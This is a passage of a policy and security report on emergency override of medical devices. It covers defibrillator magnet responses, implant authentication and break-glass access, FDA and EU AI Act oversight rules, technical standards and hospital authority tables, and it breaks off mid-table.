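| Medtronic | No shocks | Fixed rate, but the two models tested did not respond for 1.5 minutes after a programmer session; the Micra leadless model never responds |
| Microport | No shocks, sometimes for up to 2.5 minutes after removal | Fixed rate, with stronger pulses |

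The Biotronik delay could easily mislead a team. If a cardiologist checks the driver's implant with a programmer and the shocks start again after the cardiologist leaves, staff may apply a magnet, see no effect and reasonably conclude that it is in the wrong place. Kreimer and colleagues found that removing and reapplying the magnet during the delay made no difference. The eight-hour limit matters most for dying patients, whose carers may leave a magnet in place to prevent distressing shocks. All seven Biotronik defibrillators in the experiment had both the delay and the limit, but other models may differ.

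Sound can help confirm that the magnet is working. Many Boston Scientific defibrillators beep for as long as the magnet is in place, newer Abbott models sound a tone for four seconds, and Medtronic models normally sound a tone for ten seconds. Silence is only weak evidence that the magnet isn't working, because a clinician may have turned the alerts off. If the magnet fails, a chest X-ray may show the manufacturer's label on the implant, or at least a recognisable shape, so the team knows which programmer to ask for.

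Clinicians can't use a magnet to find out why the shocks occurred or to change a setting. A magnet also doesn't make a defibrillator pace at a fixed rate, which some patients may need when their heart depends on pacing, such as during surgery. An electric cutting instrument can interfere with the implant's sensing and make it stop pacing. The magnet would prevent needless shocks but wouldn't restore pacing, so someone has to reprogram the device before the operation.

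James and colleagues compare access routes by their trigger, their delay, their scope and their recoverability. Delay means the time until a clinician achieves something useful. Recoverability is how well staff can return the device to a safe, controlled state afterwards. Scope covers what the route lets a person do, which they express roughly as

behaviours available through a route ⊆ normal behaviours ∪ special emergency behaviours

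Fixed-rate pacing under a magnet is a special emergency behaviour. A clinician can't choose the rate without a device programmer.

By these measures, a magnet has a short delay and usually good recoverability, although *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators* reports that certain Boston Scientific devices have an optional setting that keeps shocks off after the magnet is removed. The magnet's narrow scope is partly an advantage, because a malicious person can't use it to reprogram anything, but they could still leave a patient without protection from a lethal rhythm. The trigger is the main weakness. Anyone can buy a magnet, and *Impact of magnetic fields from tablets, laptops, smartphones, and household/leisure magnets* (2025) warns that everyday devices can also activate magnet mode by accident.

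### Codes, phones and manufacturers

To do more than a magnet allows, a clinician must be able to send the implant commands. The simplest way is to use a code that the patient carries, for instance on a bracelet. Siddiqi and colleagues object that the patient would have to wear it all the time and that anyone who stole or read it would have access. One code for all implants would be easier for hospitals to keep, but a single leak would expose every patient. Replacing that code could also be slow, since an implant may stay in the body for a decade or more. They also describe a scheme in which paramedics register in advance with the implant's manufacturer, but this helps little when a patient falls ill far from home.

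An intermediary device can carry out checks that are too demanding for a small implant. *e-SAFE* (2018) uses the patient's smartphone for this. If the patient is unconscious, the doctor unlocks the phone with the patient's finger and sends a random message from it to the doctor's phone, which completes the authentication. The paper excludes loss of the phone while the patient is unconscious as an extreme case, although a lost or broken phone is quite likely after a car crash.

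James and colleagues warn that the failure of an intermediary often blocks access to the implant. In some designs, the implant is instead secure only while the intermediary is near the patient, so a rescuer gets in by moving the intermediary away. Losing the intermediary, such as a phone, then doesn't shut out the rescuer, but a thief who takes it could leave the implant open to anyone.

The manufacturer can help without giving anyone in the hospital full control. *Performance of a remote interrogation system for the in-hospital evaluation* (Mittal, Younge et al., 2015) describes a reader that collects data from a Boston Scientific heart implant and sends it to the company by telephone line. In about half of the first 254 uses, the clinician stayed on the line and got the results almost at once. The others waited 2 to 44 minutes for a call back, with an average of 13.9 minutes.

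That reader cannot change the implant's settings, so a thief could do little harm with it, but this also limits its use in an emergency. In 53 of 509 cases (about 10%), the doctor needed someone to come urgently with a programmer. A doctor treating the crashed driver might be able to use the reader to find out why the implant was delivering shocks, but would need other equipment to stop them.

With inference from context, the system relaxes its restrictions if it detects signs of an emergency. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes this for health records. A clinician logs in and attaches monitoring equipment, and the system uses the patient's heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure as evidence of an emergency.

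An implant that relied on its own sensors to detect an emergency might stay locked because those sensors had failed. A defibrillator that missed a dangerous rhythm, for example, would not unlock when a doctor needed access. Many nerve stimulators do not measure the heartbeat at all. Readings from separate equipment would avoid both problems, but the implant would then need a way to verify that equipment.

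### Does stronger security slow rescue?

James and colleagues describe each access mechanism by its security, the time a clinician needs to intervene successfully, and how clearly investigators can later establish who did what. They claim that, for every known kind of mechanism, strengthening security beyond some threshold slows intervention. They also argue that priorities should reverse in a crisis, because refusing or delaying access may then be more dangerous than letting the wrong person in.

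The claim is plausible, since entering a PIN takes time and a stressed paramedic may get it wrong. But the paper is a narrative review that gives no value for the threshold and reports no timings of its own, so the best test is to look at delays that other researchers have measured.

*Plug-and-Play Quantum-Resistant BLE Pairing for Medical Implants via NFC Out-of-Band* (Javaid, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a clinician to pair a phone with an implant by holding the phone against the patient's body. The phone and implant exchange a secret key over the short-range radio link used for contactless payments, and the implant turns on its longer-range Bluetooth radio only after that exchange. The team tested encryption designed to resist quantum computers, using a phone and a circuit board in place of an implant. With one family of methods, the exchange took 11.4 seconds at the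 lowest security level and 20.7 seconds at the highest.

Additional encryption work on the implant's side accounted for only about 0.012 of the 9.3 extra seconds. Nearly all the rest was spent sending larger keys in small pieces, each of which the receiver had to acknowledge. A faster link or larger pieces would shorten the exchange without weakening the security. The design treats physical closeness as sufficient authorisation, so it doesn't identify the clinician. A fair comparison would have to include the time needed to identify them.

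Siddiqi and colleagues' protocol identifies the clinician and, they report, adds less than 14 milliseconds of delay. The delay is short partly because the slow checks are done before the emergency. At the start of a shift, the paramedic's smart card and reader authenticate each other through a hospital server. At the scene, the paramedic enters a PIN and holds the reader against the skin near the implant, which sends it a temporary key through the body or by ultrasound. None of this needs an internet connection.

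The 14 milliseconds do not include the time it takes to find the reader, remember the PIN and locate the implant. The shift-start check also expires after a set period. A paramedic whose check expired during a long network failure would be unable to access the implant, which is worse than a short delay. Siddiqi and colleagues suggest a version without the card or PIN for less critical implants such as nerve stimulators, but the manufacturer has to choose the version before the implant goes into use.

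Measured delays in hospitals are far longer than any of these and have other causes. *Safety and efficiency of emergency department interrogation of cardiac devices* (Neuenschwander, Peacock and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of 60 patients with possible heart implant problems. In one group, emergency nurses with about an hour's training read the implant using a programmer. In the other, the hospital called a specialist nurse or the manufacturer's representative, as usual.

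| | Emergency nurses, median wait | Usual process, median wait |
|---|---|---|
| All hours | 98.5 minutes | 166.5 minutes |
| Business hours | 102 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 97 minutes | 225 minutes |

Reading the implant took only about ten minutes. Under the usual process, much of the remaining time was spent waiting for someone with the right equipment, and staff sometimes call the wrong company's representative because they can't identify the implant from the patient or the records. Other duties and the need to obtain consent for the study slowed the nurses. Since every patient was well enough to consent, these waits don't show how quickly staff would respond to someone like the driver.

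*Technician-Supported Remote Interrogation of CIEDs* (2016) compared 7,044 remote readings of Medtronic implants with 217 requests for a company representative to attend. In emergency departments, the average wait was 23 minutes with the remote system and 82 without it. The study was not randomised, but the difference is large. The remote system saved time because a representative no longer had to travel to the hospital, not because it removed a password.

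Requiring a particular company's programmer adds little security. Siddiqi and colleagues say that manufacturers have typically relied on keeping their communication methods secret, and that researchers have repeatedly broken in anyway. The requirement therefore delays rescuers without reliably stopping attackers. A common standard with proper encryption, and one type of reader for every ambulance, could improve both speed and security. James and colleagues may be right that the two eventually conflict, but current implants seem well short of that point.

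Under a common standard, manufacturers would have to agree on who issues the digital certificates that identify genuine readers, and an attacker who compromised that issuer could threaten every maker's implants. Hospitals would also need to cancel stolen cards and readers promptly, although any already authorised for offline use might keep working until their authorisation expired.

Researchers could test the trade-off by having paramedics treat a simulated patient whose implant requires touch alone, touch and a PIN, or touch, a PIN and a card. Observers would record how long each team took to give its first effective command. They should also count the teams that never gained access, since an average of the successful attempts would leave out the worst outcome.

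### Allow now, review later

Break-glass access is meant to avoid the conflict by letting the clinician in first and checking afterwards. In health records, according to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, the clinician must give a reason for the override, and someone later reviews the automatic log. Hospitals use a similar arrangement for medication cabinets. The approach suits emergencies well because the doctor gets in at once and a dishonest user knows that someone will check, but it depends on those checks actually happening.

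The best evidence on emergency access comes from Australia's national record system, which lets clinicians bypass a patient's access code to prevent a serious threat to health. For *Handling of personal information* (2024), the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, surveyed 300 general practices and pharmacies. All of them had used emergency access in 2022 according to the national logs, but 145 (65%) of the 222 that answered the question said they had not. Only 28% of respondents said they recorded each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed the system's access logs. Almost half of the 89 organisations whose policies covered keeping such records did not keep them.

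An earlier audit, the Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019), found that monthly use of emergency access rose from 80 instances in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and that only 8.2% of instances were as intended, according to PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk*. The rest were not necessarily snooping. In the later survey, many organisations said they had used emergency access with the patient's consent, and some staff had used it to open their own records. Using an emergency override for convenience still makes real misuse harder to spot.

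*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study in Norway in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising their own access. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of those 50,000, the work would take more than 4,000 hours, or over two years for one person. Restrictions that are too tight for ordinary work can therefore make review impractical, because staff have to override them all day.

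Break-glass access is more dangerous on treatment devices than on records. If someone reads a record improperly, a later review can at least lead to discipline and a warning to the patient, but a review comes too late if someone has set a lethal infusion rate. It would be sensible to grant only some of the override powers this way, such as reading the device and suspending automatic control, and to keep firmer limits on changing a dose.

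*Controlled BTG* (Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman, 2020) describes how a hospital could apply break-glass access to connected medical devices. A clinician breaks the glass once for a patient, and the session covers all of that patient's pumps, monitors and other connected devices. The session has no preset time limit, because a limit might expire during a resuscitation. It lasts until a clinician ends it, and the system then returns to a known secure state.

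Access continues even if the logging fails, and staff then have to review the session by hand. Putting access first is right when a patient is dying, but it gives a malicious user a reason to disable the log first. Staff may also forget to end a session once the patient is stable. An on-screen reminder would be safer than an automatic cut-off. Tasali and colleagues formally checked that their rules grant the intended access, but left building the system and measuring its speed to future work.

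An implant's log can take up little memory. In Siddiqi and colleagues' design, the implant stores each command that changes its settings with a digital signature from the clinician's card. Each entry takes 72 bytes, so 32 kilobytes hold about 450 commands. A defibrillator may record that a magnet was present but can't record who held it. Emergency overrides of implants should be rare enough for a hospital to review every one. The patient's cardiologist is well placed to do this, since someone has to check the implant after an override anyway.

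## What law and technical standards require

A rule on overriding a medical device can require that an override exist, that it work in practice, or that a particular person have the authority to use it. A closed-loop norepinephrine pump with a "manual" button meets the first requirement. It may fail the second if staff must go through three menus to reach the button, and the third if the hospital has authorized nobody on the night shift to use it.

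### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices recommends the safeguards for takeover described earlier, including tests with users and a log of their interventions. For normal operation, it mostly assumes that the device has an override rather than recommending one. For example, it recommends that training cover how to leave an automatic mode when the user thinks the treatment is wrong for the patient.

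FDA guidance is not binding. The word "should" in it marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. The law is much more general. It requires manufacturers to control their design process, verify that the device meets its specifications and validate that it meets users' needs. Since February 2, 2026, the binding regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management that also covers these steps.

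The guidance still has some influence on manufacturers, because they generally need the FDA's permission to sell a closed-loop device. A company that skips the recommended takeover tests must convince the agency in some other way that takeovers are safe. Nurses and patients cannot use the guidance to make a manufacturer run those tests, because it "does not establish any rights for any person".

Passing a test with users also doesn't rule out a high failure rate. The FDA generally advises including at least 15 people from each user group in human factors tests. If all 15 take over correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence, as with the 15 therapists in the remote ventilator test. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence, 59 people would all have to succeed, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

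The guidance recommends that manufacturers identify who will operate the device, such as doctors, nurses or patients, and whether technicians can configure it, but it does not rank these people. The FDA regulates devices and their makers, and generally leaves hospitals to decide what each staff member may do.

### Binding US rules and changes of class

Some US rules for particular devices are binding, including a federal regulation for insulin pumps that take commands from a separate controller. It requires manufacturers to keep treatment safe when the connection drops or returns, and to test how the pump handles the interruption. The pump must also record doses, commands, malfunctions and alarms. The regulation is stricter about lost connections than the closed-loop guidance, but it covers only one type of device.

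Since 2023, federal law has also required companies to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses before selling a device that can connect to the internet. This should make it harder for an intruder to send commands to a pump, but it does not settle whose command takes priority when a nurse and a remote doctor both send genuine ones.

The FDA's recent work on AI consists mostly of recommendations. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommends that manufacturers describe how much an AI-enabled device automates compared with ordinary care. Under a separate policy, the agency can approve a plan for future changes to a device, and the manufacturer may then make those changes without a new application. An update could cause problems during a takeover if it changes how a controller behaves and staff have practised only with the old version.

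Adding autonomy can also change a device's legal route to market. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class II devices, which carry moderate risk, reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device is safe and effective. Agler warns that a class II device may need premarket approval once it gains autonomous functions.

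A higher device class probably helps with overrides mainly because the manufacturer has to supply more evidence. An ordinary infusion pump is a poor comparison for a closed-loop one, because a nurse who sets every dose never has to take over from the pump. But regulators can lower the class as they gain experience. The first US insulin system that adjusted its own background dose went through premarket approval in 2016, and by the end of 2019 the FDA had created a class II route for similar controllers, with binding conditions.

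Software that only advises may not be a medical device. According to Agler, it can fall outside FDA regulation if it processes no medical images or signals from the body and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that reads a patient's blood pressure and sets a pump does not qualify for this exclusion.

### Article 14: the ability to intervene

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring an override. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design a high-risk AI system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. According to the current text on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

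For a norepinephrine pump, the sensible reading of the rule is that the AI controller halts while the pump continues at a preset dose. Stopping the drug too could kill the patient. The wording seems to allow this, because it refers to halting the AI system, and a pump can keep infusing without one.

Other parts of the article suit software that gives advice better than devices that act, because a doctor can reverse a suggested diagnosis but cannot undo a cut or take back a drug that is already in the blood. The article also has no rule for restarting a system or for choosing between two overseers who disagree.

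Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Some flexibility is necessary, since no person could usefully interrupt a device that has to act within a second. It also lets manufacturers argue that a limited override is enough. The requirement that oversight be effective counts against that argument, but the article sets no response time or success rate for judging effectiveness.

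Many closed-loop devices may fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A blood pressure controller that uses a fixed formula is probably not AI under this definition, whereas one that learned its dosing from patient data probably is. The two could be equally dangerous, and a nurse might be unable to tell them apart.

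Fixed-formula devices still have to meet the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which generally puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class. The regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risks from a single fault and to guard against dangerous doses. It has no article on human oversight, though a manufacturer may need to provide an override to control those risks.

### Article 26: someone with authority

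The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For autonomous medical devices, the deployer is usually a hospital. The FDA guidance has no equivalent requirement.

A hospital plainly breaches Article 26 of the EU AI Act if it assigns oversight of a pump to a night nurse who does not have the access code. But it could instead assign oversight to a specialist who has the code and is asleep at home, even though the nurse has to keep the patient safe. Article 26 does not expressly require the overseer to be near the patient or to respond within a set time, and it lets deployers organise their own staff. Both bedside and central control could therefore comply.

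If a hospital had reason to think that a system might be dangerous even when staff followed the instructions, it would also have to suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. To safely suspend use of a pump that is keeping someone alive, the hospital would need a replacement ready. It would also have to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

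The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who wears an insulin pump at home has no duty to appoint an overseer.

### When the duties begin

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the European Union's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, until August 2, 2028. The previous date was August 2, 2027, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The European Parliament adopted the amendment on June 16, 2026, the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted it on June 29, and it took effect on July 27.

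The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late, so manufacturers had no agreed way to show that they complied. Until 2028, the Act's general duties include a much weaker duty on training. Organisations that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Older models may be exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a model before the deadline, the duties apply to that model, including units sold later, only if its design changes significantly. In 2032, a hospital could therefore have two AI-controlled pumps side by side and be legally required to assign an overseer to only one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whatever their age, but it is less clear which public hospitals this covers.

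The amendment also allows the Commission to limit some duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify any such limits by August 2, 2027. The Commission could use this power to relieve manufacturers of a duplicated requirement to build in oversight under Article 14, but not to relieve hospitals of their Article 26 duty to assign people to do it.

### Could the device rules change this again?

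In December 2025 the Commission made a separate proposal that could remove both duties. As part of a wider revision of the device rules, it would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's annex of product laws. Section A products have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while Section B products mostly do not.

Law firms have described the outcome differently. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* says the proposed exemption for devices will not happen because of a political deal in May 2026. Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the question to be settled mainly through the revision of the device rules, and notes that the Commission's proposal would make those rules the primary framework.

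The disagreement arises because two legislative proposals were under negotiation at once. On March 26, 2026, Parliament voted to move medical devices to Section B through the AI Act amendment (Medical Device Network, 2026). Parliament's June text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), replaced that position. The final amendment moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. Gleiss Lutz is therefore right about the amendment, but the amendment did not withdraw the other proposal, which concerns the medical device rules. That proposal was still under discussion in June, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

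If the revision moved devices to Section B, the high-risk requirements would stop applying unless the Commission adopted a further act to restore them, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains. Gleiss Lutz adds that the proposal would oblige the Commission to take those requirements into account in any such act.

| Situation | Manufacturer's duty to enable intervention (Article 14) | Hospital's duty to assign overseers (Article 26) |
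|---|---|---|
| The law after the 2026 amendment | Applies from August 2, 2028 | Applies from August 2, 2028 |
| The Commission limits duplicated duties | May shrink if device law protects patients equally | Stays |
| The revision moves devices to Section B | Ends unless a further act restores it | Ends, and may be harder to restore |

The last entry is an inference. Because the device rules mainly bind manufacturers, an act under them would more naturally restore a design requirement than a hospital staffing rule.

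### What the standards add

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, as US law did with ISO 13485. Even voluntary standards can have legal effect. In the US, a manufacturer can cite an FDA-recognised standard as evidence in its application. In the EU, a product that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement that the standard covers.

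IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop controllers, mostly covers how to develop them. The parts that the FDA cites cover fallback mode, alarms, logging, usability and instructions for users. The standard also gives manufacturers common performance measures, such as how long a controller takes to settle and how far it overshoots its target. Instructions should explain how the device works well enough for users to recognise when it is reaching its limits. This helps meet the second requirement, that an override work in practice, because a nurse who does not know that a pump is reaching its limits has no reason to take over.

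UL 2800-1 covers the safety of devices that exchange data. Suppose a hospital connects one company's monitor to another company's pump. The monitor sends the peak blood pressure, 110 mmHg, but the pump's controller is programmed to use the average, which is 65. The controller would treat 110 as the average and cut the norepinephrine, even though both devices were working as designed. The FDA recommends that manufacturers of connected systems consider the hazards identified in this standard.

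ANSI/AAMI 2700-1 provides a general model and safety requirements for a set of connected devices used on one patient. A companion standard, 2700-2-1, covers forensic data logging. If a remote doctor reduces a sedative just as a medic raises the norepinephrine, an investigator might be able to explain the jump in blood pressure from a combined record, but not from either device's log alone.

IEC 80601-2-77 covers surgical robots and builds on IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment. Where moving parts make an emergency stop necessary, the general standard requires that the operator can reach it easily and trigger it with a single action. Stopping must not create a further unacceptable hazard, which matters for an arm gripping tissue. The manufacturer can rely on the operator to prevent harm only if the operator is close enough and responds quickly enough.

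That last condition is stricter than most of the legal rules. A designer applying the standard's test to cuts as brief as those in the Seoul experiment on rabbits could not rely on the stop button alone and would need other protection, such as limits on where the instrument can go.

| Rule | Must an override exist? | Must it work in practice? | Must someone have authority? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
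| FDA closed-loop guidance | Largely assumed | Recommends tests with users | No | Recommendation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, where appropriate | Oversight must be effective, but no pass mark | No, that is left to Article 26 | Binding on devices from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | No | Overseers need competence, training and support | Yes | Binding on hospitals from August 2028 |
| IEC 60601-1, emergency stops | Only where needed to control a hazard from moving parts | Yes | No | Voluntary unless law or contract adopts it |

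No rule in the table specifies whether the bedside or a central station has priority, and neither does CR511, AAMI's report on remote control.

### Does a required stop function protect patients?

The best argument for requiring a stop function is that nobody can add one during an emergency. If the manufacturer has not provided a way to suspend a device, even a skilled doctor may be unable to help. Implanted defibrillators show how useful a built-in function can be, because staff can usually stop needless shocks by placing a magnet over the implant while they wait for the right programming device.

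Critics reply that a manufacturer can satisfy such a rule with a button that rarely helps anyone. A stop function prevents harm only if someone notices the problem, reaches the controls in time and does the right thing. If someone noticed 80% of dangerous faults, reached the controls in time for 50% of those, and then acted correctly 90% of the time, the function would protect the patient in 36% of dangerous faults. A second button would not change that figure, but an alarm that raised the chance of arriving in time to 75% would increase it to 54%.

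*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from showing what that oversight involved when a particular decision was made. If a clinician overrides an AI recommendation, for example, the question is whether the hospital could show six months later what the clinician saw and which version of the software was running. A log entry reading "user override, 03:14" would prove that the override button worked, but not that the nurse had enough information to use it well.

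The 2022 paper *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* criticised the draft article for placing little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. The paper was about public services, and Article 26 of the final Act does require overseers to have competence and authority. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies what an overseer should do during a shift, such as how often to check a pump.

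The European dispute over medical devices has mostly concerned the Act's duties as a whole. MedTech Europe, an industry association, argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that a device's AI risks are inseparable from its other risks, so a second assessment would duplicate work without making patients safer. Health Action International, a campaign group, argues in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations that go with it, and that copying the requirements into the device rules would not close the gap.

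The industry's argument about duplication is fairly strong for the stop function. A manufacturer that has already shown the device regulator that nurses can take over in time would gain little from proving it again under another law. The argument is much weaker for the hospital's duty to assign people with authority, because the device rules do not clearly include such a duty.

The requirement should be improved rather than dropped, because critics are right that a button is not enough. Regulators could ask manufacturers for the results of timed takeovers by ordinary ward staff, some of them unannounced, including attempts that came too late. Manufacturers could not pass this test just by adding a button. Testing would cost more than a checklist, and small companies might struggle to recruit enough nurses, so regulators could sensibly start with devices such as norepinephrine pumps, where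 a few minutes' delay can be fatal.

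## How hospitals assign authority, and who is liable

Neither the law nor the technical standards rank the people around an autonomous device by authority, so each hospital has to. Published hospital policies on overriding closed-loop devices seem to be rare, but hospitals have long had rules about who may overrule whom in other emergencies. The rules for directing ambulance crews, running a disaster response and opening drug cabinets each deal with part of the same problem.

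### When one hospital overrules another

In Illinois, a doctor or specially trained nurse at a hospital instructs ambulance crews by radio on how to treat patients. A resource hospital leads each regional system, which may also have associate hospitals that direct crews. The *Illinois Administrative Code* gives the resource hospital both authority over the system and responsibility for it. The Illinois Department of Public Health's *Administrative, Legal and EMS Protocols and Guidelines* require each system to have a policy for when the resource hospital overrules an associate hospital.

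Morris Hospital's *Resource Hospital Override* (2024) is one such policy, and it fits on a single page:

- Trigger: the resource hospital, which may monitor the calls, believes that the care an associate hospital is directing is not in the patient's best interest.
- Action: the resource hospital takes over communication with the crew.
- Review: the resource hospital's emergency medical director and manager go through the case with everyone involved within five working days.

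The *Loyola Emergency Medical Services System Policies* (2025), from another Illinois system, include a similar policy that adds danger to the crew as a trigger. It also lets crew members ask for an override if they think an order is inappropriate or questionable. Hospitals in that system must record the calls and keep the recordings for at least 365 days so reviewers can hear what each side said.

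Much of this arrangement would suit a pump that accepts remote commands. The resource hospital's doctor can act on a belief without first having to persuade others while the patient waits, and the crew then takes orders from one hospital instead of two. The right to request an override would also be useful on a ward, where a nurse who doubted a remote doctor's change to the pump could call in a second specialist.

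However, the policy is a poor precedent for letting a central station overrule the bedside. It settles a dispute between two hospitals, neither of which is with the patient, and the crew still gives the treatment and can question a strange order. Its review is also less independent than it could be, because both reviewers belong to the overriding hospital. For a pump, at least one reviewer should come from outside the department that took control.

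### What an incident commander can order

Many US hospitals manage disasters through the Hospital Incident Command System (HICS). Under the *HICS Guidebook* (2014), published by California's Emergency Medical Services Authority, the incident commander sets the strategy and priorities for the whole response. The commander may be the chief executive, the administrator on call or a nursing supervisor, so may not be a doctor. A separate medical care branch is responsible for treating patients.

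In a surge, the commander's team can bring in staff and equipment and decide how to share scarce resources, using a plan written beforehand. The *Operational Continuity-Cyber Incident (OCCI) Checklist* (2024), from the US health department's (HHS) 405(d) programme, covers the first 12 hours of a cyberattack. The commander approves any decision to scale back or pause services, or to divert ambulances to other hospitals. The IT chief considers locking down parts of the network and may recommend powering down all technology. The operations chief identifies which devices can work offline and what they can't do while offline.

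None of these is an order about one patient's dose, but a network shutdown can change the dose from any pump whose controller runs on a central server. Staff need to know which pumps depend on the network before anyone shuts it down. The checklist includes listing the devices and shutting down the network, but it does not require staff to finish the list first.

Instructions written for ordinary computers can be dangerous if staff apply them literally to a pump. The *Cyber Incident Response Checklist* from ASPR TRACIE, a US government preparedness service, recommends immediately disconnecting equipment that an attack may have affected. For a norepinephrine pump, that has to mean disconnecting it from the network while leaving it connected to the patient. ACCE's *Medical Device Incident Investigation (MDII) Guidebook*, which the Veterans Health Administration wrote for its own hospitals, has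 better wording. It requires staff to take an infected device out of patient care "as soon as safely possible", which leaves time to find a replacement.

When life-saving equipment runs short, disaster plans apply to individual patients. Under AHMC Health's *Crisis Care Continuum Guidelines* (2021), a triage officer or team scores patients who may need intensive care. A committee hears appeals and reviews any assessment that could lead the hospital to reallocate a life-sustaining treatment. ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation Annex* is a template for writing such a process. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, staff in many hospitals were unsure who was supposed to make these decisions.

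A commander should therefore be able to declare a pump shortage and start the triage process, but not change a patient's target from the command centre. The cyberattack checklist also has a default rule worth copying, under which the incident commander takes on the tasks of any unfilled command post. A hospital that gives a specialist authority over a pump needs a similar rule for when the specialist can't be reached.

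### Drug cabinets and the Vaught case

On many wards, nurses take drugs from an automated dispensing cabinet, a locked, computer-controlled cupboard. Normally the cabinet releases a drug for a patient after a pharmacist checks the doctor's order. An override skips the pharmacist's check. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, allows this mainly when waiting would harm the patient, or when a doctor personally controls how the drug is ordered, prepared and given.

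Each hospital decides which drugs staff may take this way. The list typically includes adrenaline, naloxone (which reverses opioids), concentrated glucose for very low blood sugar, and drugs for inserting a breathing tube. Pharmacists usually audit the overrides to check that each had a doctor's order and was urgent. They may also look for wards or individuals with unusually many overrides.

In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, 75, was waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center when a doctor prescribed the sedative Versed for her anxiety. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, couldn't find it in the drug cabinet, which listed it under its generic name, midazolam. Vaught used the cabinet's override, typed "VE" and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap, and did not stay to monitor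 Murphey after the injection. Murphey died the next day.

In March 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital, although an investigator testified that state officials had found it bore a heavy burden of responsibility.

Vaught said nurses at the hospital used overrides every day. According to Kaiser Health News, Murphey's care alone involved at least 20 overrides in three days. At that rate, a ward of 30 patients would produce 200 a day, too many for a pharmacist to review properly.

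The cabinet's override also removed too much protection. Doctors may need vecuronium quickly when inserting a breathing tube, but a nurse fetching a sedative had no need to see it. Medication safety specialists now recommend that cabinets require at least five letters of a drug's name during an override, and typing "VERSE" would not have brought up vecuronium. They also recommend keeping paralysing drugs in sealed, clearly labelled kits. Both changes make this mistake harder to make while preserving emergency access.

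Designers of closed-loop devices could apply the same principle. An emergency login should let a nurse take over a norepinephrine pump immediately without switching off the pump's hard dose limits or hiding the name of the drug. Exceeding a limit should require a separate step.

### A sample authority table

The tables below show how a hospital might assign authority over one device, a closed-loop norepinephrine pump in intensive care. The pump accepts remote commands and continues at a preset dose if automatic control fails. "Take over" means suspending automatic control and setting the rate by hand. The entries are untested illustrations, not any hospital's policy.

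In normal work:

| Power | Who may use it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the drug | The patient's nurse, on a doctor's order | The patient may depend on the drug, and there is time to ask |
| Take over | The patient's nurse or doctor, at the bedside | Routine care can disturb the sensor, and the nurse is usually nearest |
| Change the target | The doctor, or the nurse within a range the doctor has set | The right target depends on the diagnosis |
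| Lock others out | Whoever is working on the pump at the bedside, for ten minutes at a time | Remote changes could clash with theirs, but they may be called away |
| Restart automatic control | A nurse trained on the pump, after checking the sensor, line and patient | Only someone in the room can make these checks |

In a patient emergency:

| Power | Who may use it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the drug | Any clinician at the bedside | The drug may be wrong or leaking into the tissue, and the first to arrive may be alone for minutes |
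| Take over | Any clinician at the bedside who can run the infusion, or the remote specialist if nobody there responds within a minute | A late takeover may not help |
| Change the target | The doctor leading treatment, after a second clinician reads the number back | An unusual target may be right, so the normal range can't be relied on to catch typing errors |
| Lock others out | The doctor leading treatment, with a prompt to renew every ten minutes | The team needs one set of orders, and the lock must not outlast the emergency |
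| Restart automatic control | The leading doctor and a nurse trained on the pump, together | The team may have given other drugs by syringe, so the decision needs knowledge of both patient and pump |

In a hospital-wide event:

| Power | Who may use it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
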